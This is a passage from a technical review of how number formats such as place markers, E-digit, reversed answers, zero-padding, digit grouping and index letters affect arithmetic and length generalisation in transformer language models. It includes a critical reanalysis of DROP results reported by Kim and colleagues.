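| T5-770M | 0.442 | 0.373 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| T5-3B | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.865 |

T5-3B clearly extrapolated. If errors in different digits are independent, getting 98.8% of such long sums right requires a per-digit accuracy of about 99.98%. Yet Nogueira and colleagues write in their introduction that models "cannot extrapolate". *Have You Seen That Number?* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that these surface forms "fail to extrapolate". *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the more careful claim that accuracy is lower outside the training range than inside it.

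The stronger statement is wrong if read literally, because the table contains a counterexample. Nogueira and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that no model learned a rule that works at every length, and their other results support it quite well.

The three larger models scored zero on 20-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 15 digits. That gap is only five digits, compared with ten in the table. A model with a general rule for addition would not need training on 50-digit numbers to add longer ones.

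The relative increase in length doesn't explain the difference either. T5-770M, trained on up to 30 digits, got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit problems right at various points in training, even though the numbers were twice as long. It did about as well when trained on up to 50 digits. A model may need to see many different lengths before it learns how one place follows another, but the experiments don't test this.

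Accuracy on longer numbers was also unstable. Changing the random seed that generated the training data shifted it by 20 to 40 percentage points, so T5-220M's lead over T5-770M in the table may be due to chance. Using 10 million examples instead of 100,000 did not help. Accuracy within the training range always reached 100%, but accuracy beyond it began to fall at a point in training that varied greatly from run to run.

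Models trained on long numbers can also fail on shorter ones. Nogueira and colleagues trained T5-220M on 100,000 additions in which 90% of the numbers had 60 digits and nearly all the others had 58 or 59. The model scored perfectly on a test with the same mix of lengths, but only 0.014 on a test with equal shares of every length from 2 to 60 digits. One in 59 of those problems, or 0.017, had 60-digit numbers, so the model may have solved little else. All the place markers in the shorter problems had appeared often in training, but the model still could not use them there. When the training data had equal shares of every length, the model scored 1.000 on both tests.

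### The jump from 10e38 to 10e27

Place markers make the two numbers in the question easy to align. But the model also has to write the markers in its answer, in the right order and without leaving any out. Nogueira and colleagues found that longer answers went wrong at this step.

Nogueira and colleagues give an example from T5-770M, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits and tested on 60-digit numbers. The correct answer has 61 digits, with markers from 10e60 down to 10e0. The model wrote the first 23 markers correctly, from 10e60 to 10e38. It then skipped ten places, writing 10e27 instead of 10e37, and continued correctly to 10e0, so its answer had 51 digits. They saw such jumps at different model sizes, amounts of data and number lengths, including in models trained on 20 digits and tested on 30.

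T5-770M left out digits from the middle of its answer but ended in the right place, after 10e0. This does not fit a common explanation for failures on long outputs, which is that the model stops too early. Language models end their output by writing a special end-of-sequence token, and in training they never see an output that continues past a certain length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) examined how this affects longer sequences. If T5-770M had stopped for this reason, its answer would have ended at around 10e30, after about 31 digits, the longest in its training data, but it wrote twenty more.

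That counts against early stopping as the cause of this error, but it doesn't rule out a subtler effect that Newman and colleagues found. They trained small recurrent networks on sequences of brackets, with and without an end-of-sequence token, and tested them on sequences about ten times longer. Networks trained without the token closed 86% to 98% of brackets correctly, compared with 60% to 68% for networks trained with it. The networks that had to predict the end tracked their position in the sequence, and this tracking broke down beyond the trained lengths. Something similar could disturb T5's countdown even if T5 ends the answer correctly.

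Early stopping may explain the poor results in the reversed format. When the model writes the lowest place first, it may stop after the highest place it saw in training instead of continuing with an unfamiliar marker. In the usual order, it has to write the highest marker first, which commits it to a length. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that this is why T5-220M scored 0.862 in the usual order and zero in the reversed one. Later work with other encodings got much better results from the reversed format.

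Zhou and colleagues' Pythia models made a comparable mistake without any markers. The models trained from random weights never multiplied longer numbers correctly, but they often got the beginning and end of the answer right, with repeated and meaningless tokens in between.

### A separate marker for every place

The 10e-based form has a different marker for each power of ten. Kim and colleagues point out that the model therefore has to learn more markers as numbers get longer. What it learns about 10e5 doesn't automatically apply to 10e6.

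Even within the training range, the highest markers appear in few examples. Nogueira and colleagues usually built their training sets by choosing a length at random and then drawing two numbers of that length. With lengths from 2 to 30 digits, every question contains 10e0 and 10e1, and about half contain 10e15. Only one in 29 contains 10e29, or about 34 in a set of 1,000. The marker 10e30 is even rarer because it appears only in answers, when adding two 30-digit numbers produces a final carry. Training mostly on the longest numbers would include the high markers more often, but it also caused T5-220M to fail on shorter numbers.

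A model gets no practice with markers above its training range. In the example above, the model had never seen any marker from 10e31 to 10e60 during its arithmetic training, and it jumped from these back to a familiar one, 10e27. This suggests that it slipped into a sequence it had practiced, but lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the 23 markers before the jump were just as new.

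The model could copy most of the markers from the question, but not 10e60, since 60-digit numbers only go up to 10e59, so it must have had some idea of how the markers continue. The markers are ordinary text, and T5 had presumably learned in pretraining that 60 comes after 59. A marker added as a new token would lack this help, as did the new digit tokens in Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

One way to avoid the problem is to use the same place signal at every length. Kim and colleagues' E-digit form uses a single reusable marker followed by the number of the place. In *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026), a transformer instead reads a number's vector one place at a time, using a mapping learned on short numbers. With digit tokens alone, this transformer solved 92.5% of problems at 12 digits, the longest length in training, and none beyond that. With the place-by-place reading, it solved 92.5%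 at 20 digits, though in a single run with 200 problems per length.

### Calculon

In Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, a program inserted the markers into the question. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition*, Muffo, Cocco and Bertino (2023) instead trained a model to insert the place words itself. They first presented the model, Calculon, in 2022. It is a version of GPT-2 with about 117 million parameters, and it receives ordinary numbers and writes out a calculation before it answers.

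To add 1201 and 1302, Calculon rewrites 1201 as "1 units, 0 tens, 2 hundreds, 1 thousands" and does the same with 1302. It then adds the two lists to get 3 units, 0 tens, 5 hundreds and 2 thousands, and converts the result to 2503.

Muffo and colleagues compared it with two other versions of GPT-2, trained on the same 12,000 pairs of numbers. One was trained on only the problem and the result. In the other, spaces separated the digits, as in "1 2 0 1 plus 1 3 0 2 = 2 5 0 3", so each digit had its own token but no place word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

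| Task | Plain numbers | Spaced digits | Calculon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 2 digits | 53.35 | 90.10 | 99.75 |
| Addition, 3 digits | 5.60 | 77.75 | 81.95 |
| Addition, 4 digits | 0.05 | 67.10 | 80.05 |
| Addition, 5 digits | 0.00 | 57.95 | 72.85 |
| Subtraction, 5 digits | 0.00 | 0.15 | 75.65 |
| Multiplication, 2 digits | 5.25 | 5.10 | 14.65 |

Most of the improvement over plain numbers came from separating the digits. The place words seem to add another 15 points at five digits, and far more in subtraction. Muffo and colleagues attribute this difference to the information about magnitude that the words provide. But Calculon also writes the units first, while the spaced version keeps the usual order. Since writing the units first can make carrying easier on its own, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the words.

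There is some direct evidence that Calculon lines up digits by place value. Muffo and colleagues measured how strongly each earlier token influenced the digit the model was writing. The units digits of the two numbers had the most influence on the units digit of their sum, and the patterns for the tens and hundreds were similar.

Muffo and colleagues tested Calculon on pairs of numbers that did not occur in training, but the training and test sets both contained numbers of two to five digits. The result they describe as generalisation to "unseen numbers" is therefore interpolation. They left tests of longer numbers to future work, so Calculon provides no evidence that place words extend a model's range. Even within the training range, it got more than a quarter of five-digit sums wrong.

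The decomposition also failed with GPT-3, a model with about 175 billion parameters, when it appeared only in a prompt with four worked examples. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right with ordinary examples, but only 3% of them with decomposed ones. Muffo and colleagues suspect that the long prompt distracted the model from the task.

### Markers combined with written steps

Place markers can also help a model tell identical digits apart. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but failed beyond about 30 digits when the number was one digit repeated. In a random number, the model can find its place from the last few digits it has written, but in a row of 2s those digits are the same at every position.

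Qian and colleagues therefore put a different letter beside each digit, so that 2 2 2 became A 2 B 2 C 2, and combined these letters with written calculation steps. Accuracy improved on numbers as long as those in the examples, but not much on longer ones.

Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues (2022), in *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation*, got further with a similar combination. They gave a later GPT-3 model five worked additions with numbers of up to five digits, each with marker tokens and a written explanation. The model then added numbers of up to 14 digits, with about 60% accuracy at the longest lengths and 73% overall. A T5 model they trained without explanations on 100,000 additions of two- to five-digit numbers was perfect up to five digits but failed beyond six.

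This goes well beyond the length of the examples in the prompt, but GPT-3 may have seen longer additions during pretraining, so the true training range is unknown. The markers' contribution is also unclear, because Bueno and colleagues don't report testing markers and explanations separately for addition. They did so on another task, in which the model turns commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions and numbers each repetition. Accuracy on longer sequences was 2.5% with explanations alone, 22.5% with markers alone and 95.2% with both.

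## E-digit: one reusable place marker, tested on reading comprehension

The E-digit form of Kim and colleagues marks every place with the same token, "e", whereas the 10e-based form has a separate marker for each place. An ordinary digit after the "e" gives the power of ten, so 2015 becomes "2 e 3 0 e 2 1 e 1 5 e 0", meaning 2 × 10³, 0 × 10², 1 × 10¹ and 5 × 10⁰.

Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a shared marker extrapolates better than a separate marker for each place. The model practices with "e" on every digit of every training number, and it can apply what it learns at one place to any other.

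However, the "e" only signals that a place number comes next. If the training data has no numbers in the tens of millions, it may include both "e" and "7" but not "e 7", and the model still has to infer that place 7 is one above place 6. E-digit therefore replaces an unknown token with a new combination of known ones. That should be easier to handle, because the model can learn the order of the digits from other text, but it may still fail.

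The form also has drawbacks. It uses three tokens per digit, and the same token can be a digit in one position and a place number in another. Kim and colleagues don't explain how to write decimals or places from ten up. The obvious extension to higher places would write an eleven-digit number starting with 25 as "2 e 1 0 5 e 9" and so on. This can be decoded, because the last token before each "e" is always a digit of the number. But until the model reads further, "e 1 0" could mean either place 10 or place 1 followed by the digit 0.

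*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* instead proposes a different suffix for each group of three digits, so 1234567 becomes "1m 234k 567". This takes far fewer tokens, but the suffixes end at q, for quadrillion, and anything larger would need a new one.

### DROP with larger numbers

Kim and colleagues tested E-digit on *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), where a model has to find the relevant numbers in a passage and decide what to do with them. Crowd workers wrote its 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of them reports of American football games. The workers could submit only questions that an existing reading-comprehension model got wrong. Kim and colleagues modified the development set, which has 9,536 questions.

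They used a program that finds numbers in text and sorts them into types, such as dates, percentages and amounts of money. They then changed the quantities, cardinals (plain counts) and amounts of money in one of four ways. Add(10) and Add(100) add 10 and 100 to each number, while Factor(10) and Factor(100) multiply each number by 10 and 100. They left dates, times, percentages and ordinals unchanged, since multiplying the year 1926 by 100, for example, would make no sense.

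In one example, a county has 49,927 people, 18,009 households and 12,192 families, and the answer to the question is their sum, 80,128. Factor(100) changes the numbers to 4,992,700, 1,800,900 and 1,219,200, and the answer to 8,012,800.

Some of the resulting text is inconsistent or implausible. The same passage originally gave the population density as 48 people per square mile, with 19 per square kilometre in brackets. The program changed the 48 to 4,800 but left the 19 alone. In Kim and colleagues' poster, a 45-yard field goal becomes a 4,500-yard one, far longer than a football field. A model's lower score on these passages may therefore be partly due to the odd text.

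### Four existing models

Kim and colleagues first ran four existing models on the changed questions. One was NAQANet, which Wallace and colleagues had tested in 2019. NumNet adds a graph that records which numbers in the passage are larger than which others, and NumNet+ combines this approach with RoBERTa. When a question needs addition or subtraction, these three models only assign +1, −1 or 0 to each number in the passage, and a calculator then adds up the signed numbers.

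The fourth model, GenBERT, writes its answer digit by digit, so the network does the arithmetic. Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) built it from BERT in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*. Before training it on DROP, they trained it on a million generated calculations with numbers up to 20,000 and on 2.5 million generated questions about short passages. This extra training raised its F1 score on DROP from 49.3 to 72.3.

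The table gives F1 scores on the original and changed development sets.

| Model | Original | Add(10) | Add(100) | Factor(10) | Factor(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 49.24 | 43.61 | 40.34 | 34.09 | 26.01 |
| NumNet | 68.31 | 61.12 | 60.75 | 43.84 | 31.68 |
| NumNet+ | 84.42 | 66.19 | 66.05 | 66.01 | 58.80 |
| GenBERT | 72.30 | 63.80 | 59.72 | 47.58 | 45.10 |

All four models did worse, and each scored lowest on Factor(100). But Add(10) lowered NumNet+'s score by 18 points, although adding 10 to a number rarely takes it out of the training range. NumNet and NumNet+ each scored almost the same on Add(100) as on Add(10). If unfamiliar numbers were the main problem, the larger shift should have lowered their scores further.

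### Adding 100 can make the answer key wrong

Kim and colleagues changed the answers in the same way as the passages. They write that the distributive law keeps the answers valid under multiplication, and that the same rule applies to the other changes. They are right about multiplication, but the rule does not hold for addition.

Suppose the answer is a sum of numbers x_i from the passage, each with a sign s_i of +1 or −1. The two kinds of change then give:

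Σ s_i · (F · x_i) = F · Σ s_i · x_i

Σ s_i · (x_i + N) = Σ s_i · x_i + N · Σ s_i

In the first line, the new answer is F times the old one, which matches the answer key. In the second, the answer rises by N times the sum of the signs. The key always adds N once, so it is right only if the signs sum to 1, as they do when the answer is a single number from the passage, such as the longest field goal.

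For a difference, the signs sum to 0. Field goals of 53 and 24 yards differ by 29. After Add(100), they are 153 and 124 yards and still differ by 29, but the changed key has 129. For a sum of two numbers, the signs sum to 2. Field goals of 45 and 49 yards total 94. After Add(100), they total 294, but the changed key has 194. In the county example, the correct new total would be 80,428, but the key would have 80,228.

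Kim and colleagues limit this problem with a rule that accepts both the old and the new value if the original answer is between 0 and 9, because it may be a count. The rule also helps when the answer is a small difference between two numbers.

Many questions could still have a wrong answer key. In a sample of 350 DROP questions, Dua and colleagues found that 28.8% required subtraction and 11.7% addition. Not all of these have a wrong key, since some have small answers and others are about dates. About 62% of GenBERT's number answers matched the key under Add(100), so the key can hardly be wrong for more than about 38% of those questions.

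The answer key would be hard to correct automatically because DROP gives the answer to each question but not the calculation behind it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem in their earlier test by leaving the passage unchanged and altering only the vectors that stood for its numbers inside NAQANet, so the original answers remained correct. Adding a random number from 1 to 20 lowered the model's overall F1 by 1.5 points, compared with 5.6 points for Add(10). The two tests differ in other ways, but wrong answer keys probably explain much of the gap.

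The Factor sets may have a problem too, because some answers may have been changed when they should have stayed the same. One DROP question asks how many years after his marriage in 1543 a man inherited a title in 1553. Kim and colleagues left dates unchanged, so the correct answer is still 10, but a program could easily classify that 10 as a cardinal and change it to 1,000. Answers calculated from percentages carry the same risk. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2019) reports that its model answered 11.5% of development questions by subtracting a percentage from 100, and was nearly always right. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they classified such answers.

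This might help explain NumNet's fall from 68.31 to 31.68. Multiplying every changed number by 100 preserves their order, and the calculator works correctly on large numbers. So NumNet must have picked the wrong numbers much more often, unless part of the key was wrong.

### E-digit compared with other forms

Kim and colleagues compared surface forms using only GenBERT, because the other three models can't write an answer in a new form. They rewrote the DROP training data in each form and trained GenBERT on it. On the original questions, GenBERT with E-digit scored slightly lower than ordinary GenBERT, with an F1 score of 71.05 compared with 72.30. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because GenBERT's earlier arithmetic training didn't include the markers.

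Under Factor(100), E-digit scored 63.98, well above the 10-based form at 56.47. Under Add(100), E-digit scored 68.24, and plain digits were almost as good at 67.90.

But some of these totals can't be right. Kim and colleagues also report separate scores for number answers, date answers and all other answers, and the total should be their weighted average. Under Add(100), plain digits scored 64.58, 33.92 and 56.98 on the three types, so the total can't be higher than 64.58, yet it is reported as 67.90. According to Hu and colleagues, 61.9% of the development questions have number answers, 1.6% have dates and 36.5% have words from the text. The table compares the reported totals with averages calculated from these shares.

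| Form | Add(100), reported | Add(100), from parts | Factor(100), reported | Factor(100), from parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GenBERT | 59.72 | 59.8 | 45.10 | 48.1 |
| 10e-based | 64.98 | 66.4 | 49.94 | 50.6 |
| 10-based | 67.85 | 67.4 | 56.47 | 51.7 |
| Plain digits | 67.90 | 61.3 | 51.76 | 51.8 |
| E-digit | 68.24 | 75.8 | 63.98 | 63.9 |

Under Factor(100), the E-digit total matches its parts, but the total for the 10-based form is almost five points higher than its parts give. If both totals are recalculated from their parts, E-digit leads by about 12 points instead of 7.5.

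The Add(100) results are harder to interpret. Combining the separate scores gives E-digit an overall score of 75.8, which is higher than its score on the original, easier questions. It seems more likely that some of the separate scores are wrong than that larger numbers improved the model.

### Scores for number answers

The F1 score may favour forms with markers. DROP's scoring rule gives no credit when the number in an answer is wrong, so F1 and exact match should be nearly equal on number answers. For ordinary GenBERT under Add(100), they are 62.06 and 62.05. For E-digit, F1 is 75.03 but exact match is 62.42, and the gaps for the two older marker forms are 8 to 12 points.

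A possible cause is that the scoring program treated each token of a spaced-out number as a separate word. In E-digit, 94 is "9 e 1 4 e 0" and 34 is "3 e 1 4 e 0", so a model answering 34 when the correct answer is 94 would still match five of the six tokens. Kim and colleagues don't report converting answers back to ordinary numbers before scoring. Token-by-token scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because E-digit has the smallest gap under Factor(100).

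Exact match on number answers is therefore the better measure. Under Add(100), all five forms scored between 62.05 and 62.55, so E-digit had no advantage. Under Factor(100), E-digit scored 61.56, while the others scored between 39.11 and 41.64. Ordinary GenBERT scores about 75 on number answers in the original questions, so E-digit recovered more than half of what the other forms lost under Factor(100).

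This is the best evidence for the hypothesis. The 10-based and 10e-based forms also mark every digit's place, yet neither did better than plain digits. By this measure, place information helped only when all places shared a marker, though Kim and colleagues conclude that it is important for extrapolation.

Factor(100) is a fairly easy test of arithmetic, however. When two whole numbers are each multiplied by 100, their sum keeps its digits and gains two zeros at the end. For example, 45 + 49 = 94 becomes 4,500 + 4,900 = 9,400. The carries are the same but occur two places higher. A model that can shift a familiar calculation two places will pass, even if it couldn't handle a longer chain of carries.

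### Dates and chance

E-digit also did much better than ordinary GenBERT on questions whose answer is a date. Its exact-match score was 50.96 versus 33.12 under Add(100), and 41.40 versus 17.85 under Factor(100). Kim and colleagues cite this as evidence that the "e" embedding represents out-of-range numbers well.

Kim and colleagues did not change the dates, so a better score on them can't come from reading larger dates, although it could come from the larger numbers around them causing fewer errors. The 10-based form also did well on dates. They suggest that the model learned to associate the marker 1000 with years, which would be a benefit of familiar numbers rather than extrapolation.

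Only about 150 development questions have date answers, so a few dozen questions account for these differences. Kim and colleagues give one score for each form and don't report how much the scores vary between training runs with different random seeds. E-digit's 0.34-point lead over plain digits under Add(100) is about 32 questions out of 9,536, which could easily be chance. Its 20-point lead on number answers under Factor(100) is much less likely to be chance, but its size is uncertain without repeated runs.

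Another comparison also suggests caution. Kim and colleagues describe ordinary GenBERT as using subword tokens, but Geva and colleagues had already made it split numbers into digits. GenBERT splits 14 into "1" and "##4", where "##" marks a token that continues a word. The plain-digit form differs only in treating the 4 as a separate word, yet its reported total was 8.2 points higher under Add(100) and 6.7 points higher under Factor(100). Such a small change seems unlikely to matter that much, so retraining or errors in the totals may account for some of the difference.

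### Rare numbers and unseen numbers

Kim and colleagues call the changed numbers unseen, but most of them were probably within the training range. Their own count of the DROP training data gives these figures.

| Type | How many | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 33,732 | 31 | 48,466,928 |
| Quantity | 23,072 | 27 | 4,000,160 |
| Money | 1,561 | 289.5 | 653,422,000 |

If the development set is similar, Factor(100) turns a typical cardinal into about 3,100 and a typical quantity into about 2,700, both far below the largest training values. The thousands place is also very common in training, because the passages contain about 30,000 dates, most with a four-digit year. Only a number that was already very large, such as a country's population, would move to a place that never appeared in training.

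Large numbers were still rare in training. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) describes DROP's numbers as mostly two or three digits long. Even a number that is common elsewhere, such as 4,500, is certainly unusual as a yardage. So the test mainly measures how well a model handles rare numbers in unexpected contexts. A shared marker may well help, since it is trained at every digit place. But this is a gain in data efficiency, like much of the benefit that Nogueira and colleagues found for their markers. Kim and colleagues did not test length generalisation.

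### Later use

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the E-digit results or used the form again. The same group's next work on DROP, *Exploiting Numerical-Contextual Knowledge to Improve Numerical Reasoning in Question Answering* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2022), also started from GenBERT but gave it numbers as plain digits. *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions* (2023) likewise used one token per digit for DROP and found this important for good results.

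Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?*, review several ways of rewriting numbers in a model's input, including Calculon's place words and scientific notation, but not E-digit. They also cite a problem much like the one E-digit was meant to solve. FLAN, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, lost 10% of its performance with single-digit tokens when the numbers in a question were scaled up to the thousands.

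## Digit order, padding, grouping and index letters

Place markers explicitly give the model each digit's power of ten. Smaller changes to the text help with only part of the calculation: finding a digit's place, aligning digits of equal place, or carrying. The table shows 653 + 49 = 702 written in each format.

| Change | Written form | What gets easier |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed answer | 653+49=207 | Carrying |
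| Zero-padding | 0653+0049=0702 | Finding place and aligning, at one fixed length |
| Random spaces | 6 53+4 9=7 02 | Nothing directly, but fixed positions stop working as a shortcut |
| Grouping from the right | No change below four digits | Finding a digit's place within its token |
| Digit count (NumeroLogic) | {3:653}+{2:49}={3:702} | Finding place |
| Index letters | a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2 | Aligning |

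### Units digit first

In the usual order, the model has to write the 7 of 702 first. That digit depends on every column, because the tens digits sum to 9 and so the carry from the units continues into the hundreds.

When the answer is reversed, the model writes the 2 first, which depends only on 3 + 9. The 0 depends on 5 + 4 and one carry, and the 7 on 6 + 0 and one carry. The carries don't appear in the text, but the model can recover each one from the column it has just finished. A column produced a carry exactly when its written digit is smaller than the sum of the two digits being added. So the units column, where 2 is smaller than 3 + 9, produced a carry, and the hundreds column, where 7 is larger than 6 + 0, did not.

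Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* by training NanoGPT, a GPT-style model with 10.6 million parameters, from random weights to add numbers of up to three digits. Accuracy levelled off slightly above 85% with answers in the usual order, even with 10,000 examples, but jumped to nearly 100% at around 2,500 examples when the answers were reversed. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also reports that reversed answers need fewer examples, and suggests a further reason. During training, the model predicts each digit given the correct earlier digits. In the usual order, those leading digits can reveal something about the later ones, so the model may learn a shortcut that fails when it has to write the whole answer itself.

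These are tests of interpolation. Lee and colleagues found that reversal alone did not extend the range, as accuracy dropped sharply beyond the trained lengths. The reversed format was also more sensitive to one kind of gap in the training data. When they removed all examples with a 5 in the units place, the model trained on reversed digits got 66% of sums with such a 5 right, compared with 77% for the model trained on the usual order.

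A model that writes its answers in reverse doesn't necessarily learn the columns in the order people use. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tracked the error rate of each answer digit while small transformers learned to add four numbers. The models learned the digits in a non-human order with both normal and reversed answers. Reversal makes the school method available, but the model may still learn a different one. Writing the units first can also make long answers less accurate, as the T5 results with place markers showed.

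### Zero-padding

Zero-padding, which Nogueira and colleagues tested as the fixed-character form, lets the model align digits by learning fixed pairs of positions. In 0653+0049=0702, for example, the units digits are the fourth and ninth characters. Padding also fixes the length of the answer in advance, so the model doesn't have to predict whether a final carry adds a digit.

The largest gains come from combining padding with reversal. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 300,000 multiplications of numbers with up to five digits. Its accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers was 1% with ordinary numbers, 2% with reversed answers, 59% with padding and 100% with both. When they raised the maximum to 15 digits, the model trained with both still got at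 least 99% of products right for numbers of up to 12 digits, and 84% for two 15-digit numbers. With a maximum of 20 digits, accuracy on large numbers was poor.

The same combination works for sums of several numbers. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) writes 57 + 48 + 96 as 057+048+096=000→750→501→102. The numbers after the equals sign are the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, padded to three digits and reversed.

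For short additions, a simpler method than zero-padding may be enough. Lee and colleagues at first padded their three-digit sums with zeros, then found that a dollar sign at the start and end of each example could replace the padding.

Padding's fixed positions are also its weakness. A model that has learned to add the fourth and ninth characters has not learned which characters to add when each number has five digits. In an extreme case, Shintani's very small transformers failed on familiar sums when each number had just one more leading zero.

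### Random spaces

Random spaces between characters have the opposite purpose, since they make fixed positions useless. The units digit of the first number may be the third character in one example and the fifth in another, so the model has to find digits by some other cue, which may carry over to longer numbers.

Shen and colleagues trained models to add numbers of 2 to 10 digits, writing out the sum of each column before the answer. Without random spaces, accuracy was 1.00 at 10 digits and 0.00 at 11, where the model left out some digits and wrote only ten column sums, the most it had seen in training. Random spaces raised accuracy at 11 digits to 0.99, but they contain no information about place, and accuracy fell to 0.09 at 12 digits and zero at 13.

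### Cutting numbers from the left or the right

Splitting a number into groups of three digits from the left makes a token's place value depend on the number's length, as in the earlier example of 830208. Splitting from the right avoids this.

| Number | Cut from the left | What the tokens count | Cut from the right | What the tokens count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234567 | 123 456 7 | Ten thousands, tens, units | 1 234 567 | Millions, thousands, units |
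| 12345678 | 123 456 78 | Hundred thousands, hundreds, units | 12 345 678 | Millions, thousands, units |

Singh and Strouse measured the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer groups digits from the left. They made it group from the right by adding commas, as in 8,302,080. After eight worked examples, the commas raised accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

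Commas probably help because they group the digits, rather than because they are a familiar way to write large numbers or because the extra tokens give the model more computation. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well, even though formats like 8#302#080 are unfamiliar. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help.

GPT-3.5's errors also suggest that token alignment matters. In a larger set of 1,300 problems, splitting numbers into tokens from the left reduced accuracy little when the answer had as many digits as at least one of the two numbers being added. Accuracy fell to 8.25% when a final carry made the answer longer than both. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the first tokens of the two numbers, 830 and 352, count ten thousands, but the answer's first token, 118, counts hundred thousands. On problems with these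 longer answers, nearly every wrong answer had the first three digits right but the fourth, which starts the second token, wrong.

The number of carries made no clear difference. With either grouping, almost all the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would be added.

GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the worked examples repeated each problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem came with commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. In small models trained from scratch, how the answer is tokenized may matter more than how the problem is. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained transformers on reversed three-digit sums, separately varying whether the problem and the answer used one token per digit or one per number. Accuracy depended mainly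 on how the answer was tokenized.

Some developers have since switched to grouping digits from the right. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that does this and cites Singh and Strouse's result as the reason. The first version took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits, so the developers replaced its single search pattern with three simpler steps.

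Single-digit tokens avoid the grouping problem altogether. Dutulescu and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Yang and colleagues in which models with single-digit tokens were consistently better at arithmetic.

### The digit count before the number

A model that reads from left to right can't determine the place value of the 6 in 653 until it reaches the end of the number. *NumeroLogic* (Schwartz, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of digits in front, so that each digit's place value can be determined as soon as the model reads it. For example, 42 becomes {2:42}. For decimals, the prefix gives the number of digits on each side of the point, so 3.14 becomes {1.2:3.14}.

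In a NanoGPT model trained on five tasks at once, the prefix raised accuracy from 88.4% to nearly 100% on three-digit addition, from 73.8% to 97.2% on three-digit subtraction, and from 13.8% to 28.9% on two-digit multiplication. The gains were much smaller for Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model that was already almost perfect at five-digit addition. Its accuracy on three-digit whole-number multiplication rose from 34.2% to 35.3%.

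The prefix can also act as a small reasoning step, because the model has to predict how many digits its answer will have before it writes them. In three-digit addition, the prefix raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.1% when only the numbers in the problem had it, and to 89.3% when only the answer did. These results suggest that the reasoning effect is the weaker one, although Schwartz and colleagues write that it is the stronger. The small gain makes sense because the length of the answer can be hard to predict. The sum 653 + 346 = 999 needs a 3 and 653 + 347 = 1000 needs a 4, so the first token of the answer can depend on a carry through every column.

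Another test replaced the added symbols with spaces. On three-digit decimal multiplication, Llama 2 7B scored 24.7% with plain numbers, 24.4% with spaces in fixed places, 27.8% with random spaces and 31.0% with the prefix, so extra tokens alone don't explain the prefix's gain.

Models scored slightly lower when each digit count had its own token, such as one for all three-digit numbers, than they did with plain numbers. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that some of these tokens were too rare in training. Kim and colleagues used a reusable place marker to address the same problem. Schwartz and colleagues did not test numbers longer than those in training, whose prefixes would contain an unfamiliar digit count.

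### Index letters

Index letters, which their inventors call index hints, label digits that belong together. With one leading zero for a possible carry, the example becomes:

a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2

To find the digit that follows "c" in the answer, the model looks for the two earlier c's and reads the digits after them, 5 and 4. It then only has to add these and the carry. Transformers readily learn to find an earlier copy of the current token and look at what came next. Researchers call the part that does this an induction head. The search works the same way whether the numbers have 4 digits or 40.

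Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) introduced the letters on theoretical grounds in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. They designed a simple programming language to match what a transformer can easily compute, and conjecture that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short program in that language can solve the task at every length. Ordinary addition fails this test because the model has to calculate the position of each matching digit, and the language doesn't allow arithmetic on positions. With the letters, the model can search for the matching digit instead.

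Index letters don't help with carrying, so digit order still matters. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000 for three digits. When the answer was reversed, most of their 20 runs solved these sums perfectly once the training lengths went beyond 40 digits. None did with the answer in the usual order. Models using either order extrapolated on random sums, which rarely have long chains. Models using the usual order also extrapolated to long chains when the training data contained all chain lengths equally often.

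If the index letters always started at "a", a model trained on short numbers would never see the later letters that long numbers need. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses an ordered list of 102 symbols and starts each example at a random point in it. The sum 0653 + 0049 = 0702 might appear as f0g6h5i3 + f0g0h4i9 = f0g7h0i2. The model sees every symbol during training and learns their order, even if no training number is long enough to use them all. A letter shows only which digits share a column, because the power of ten it marks changes from one example to the next.

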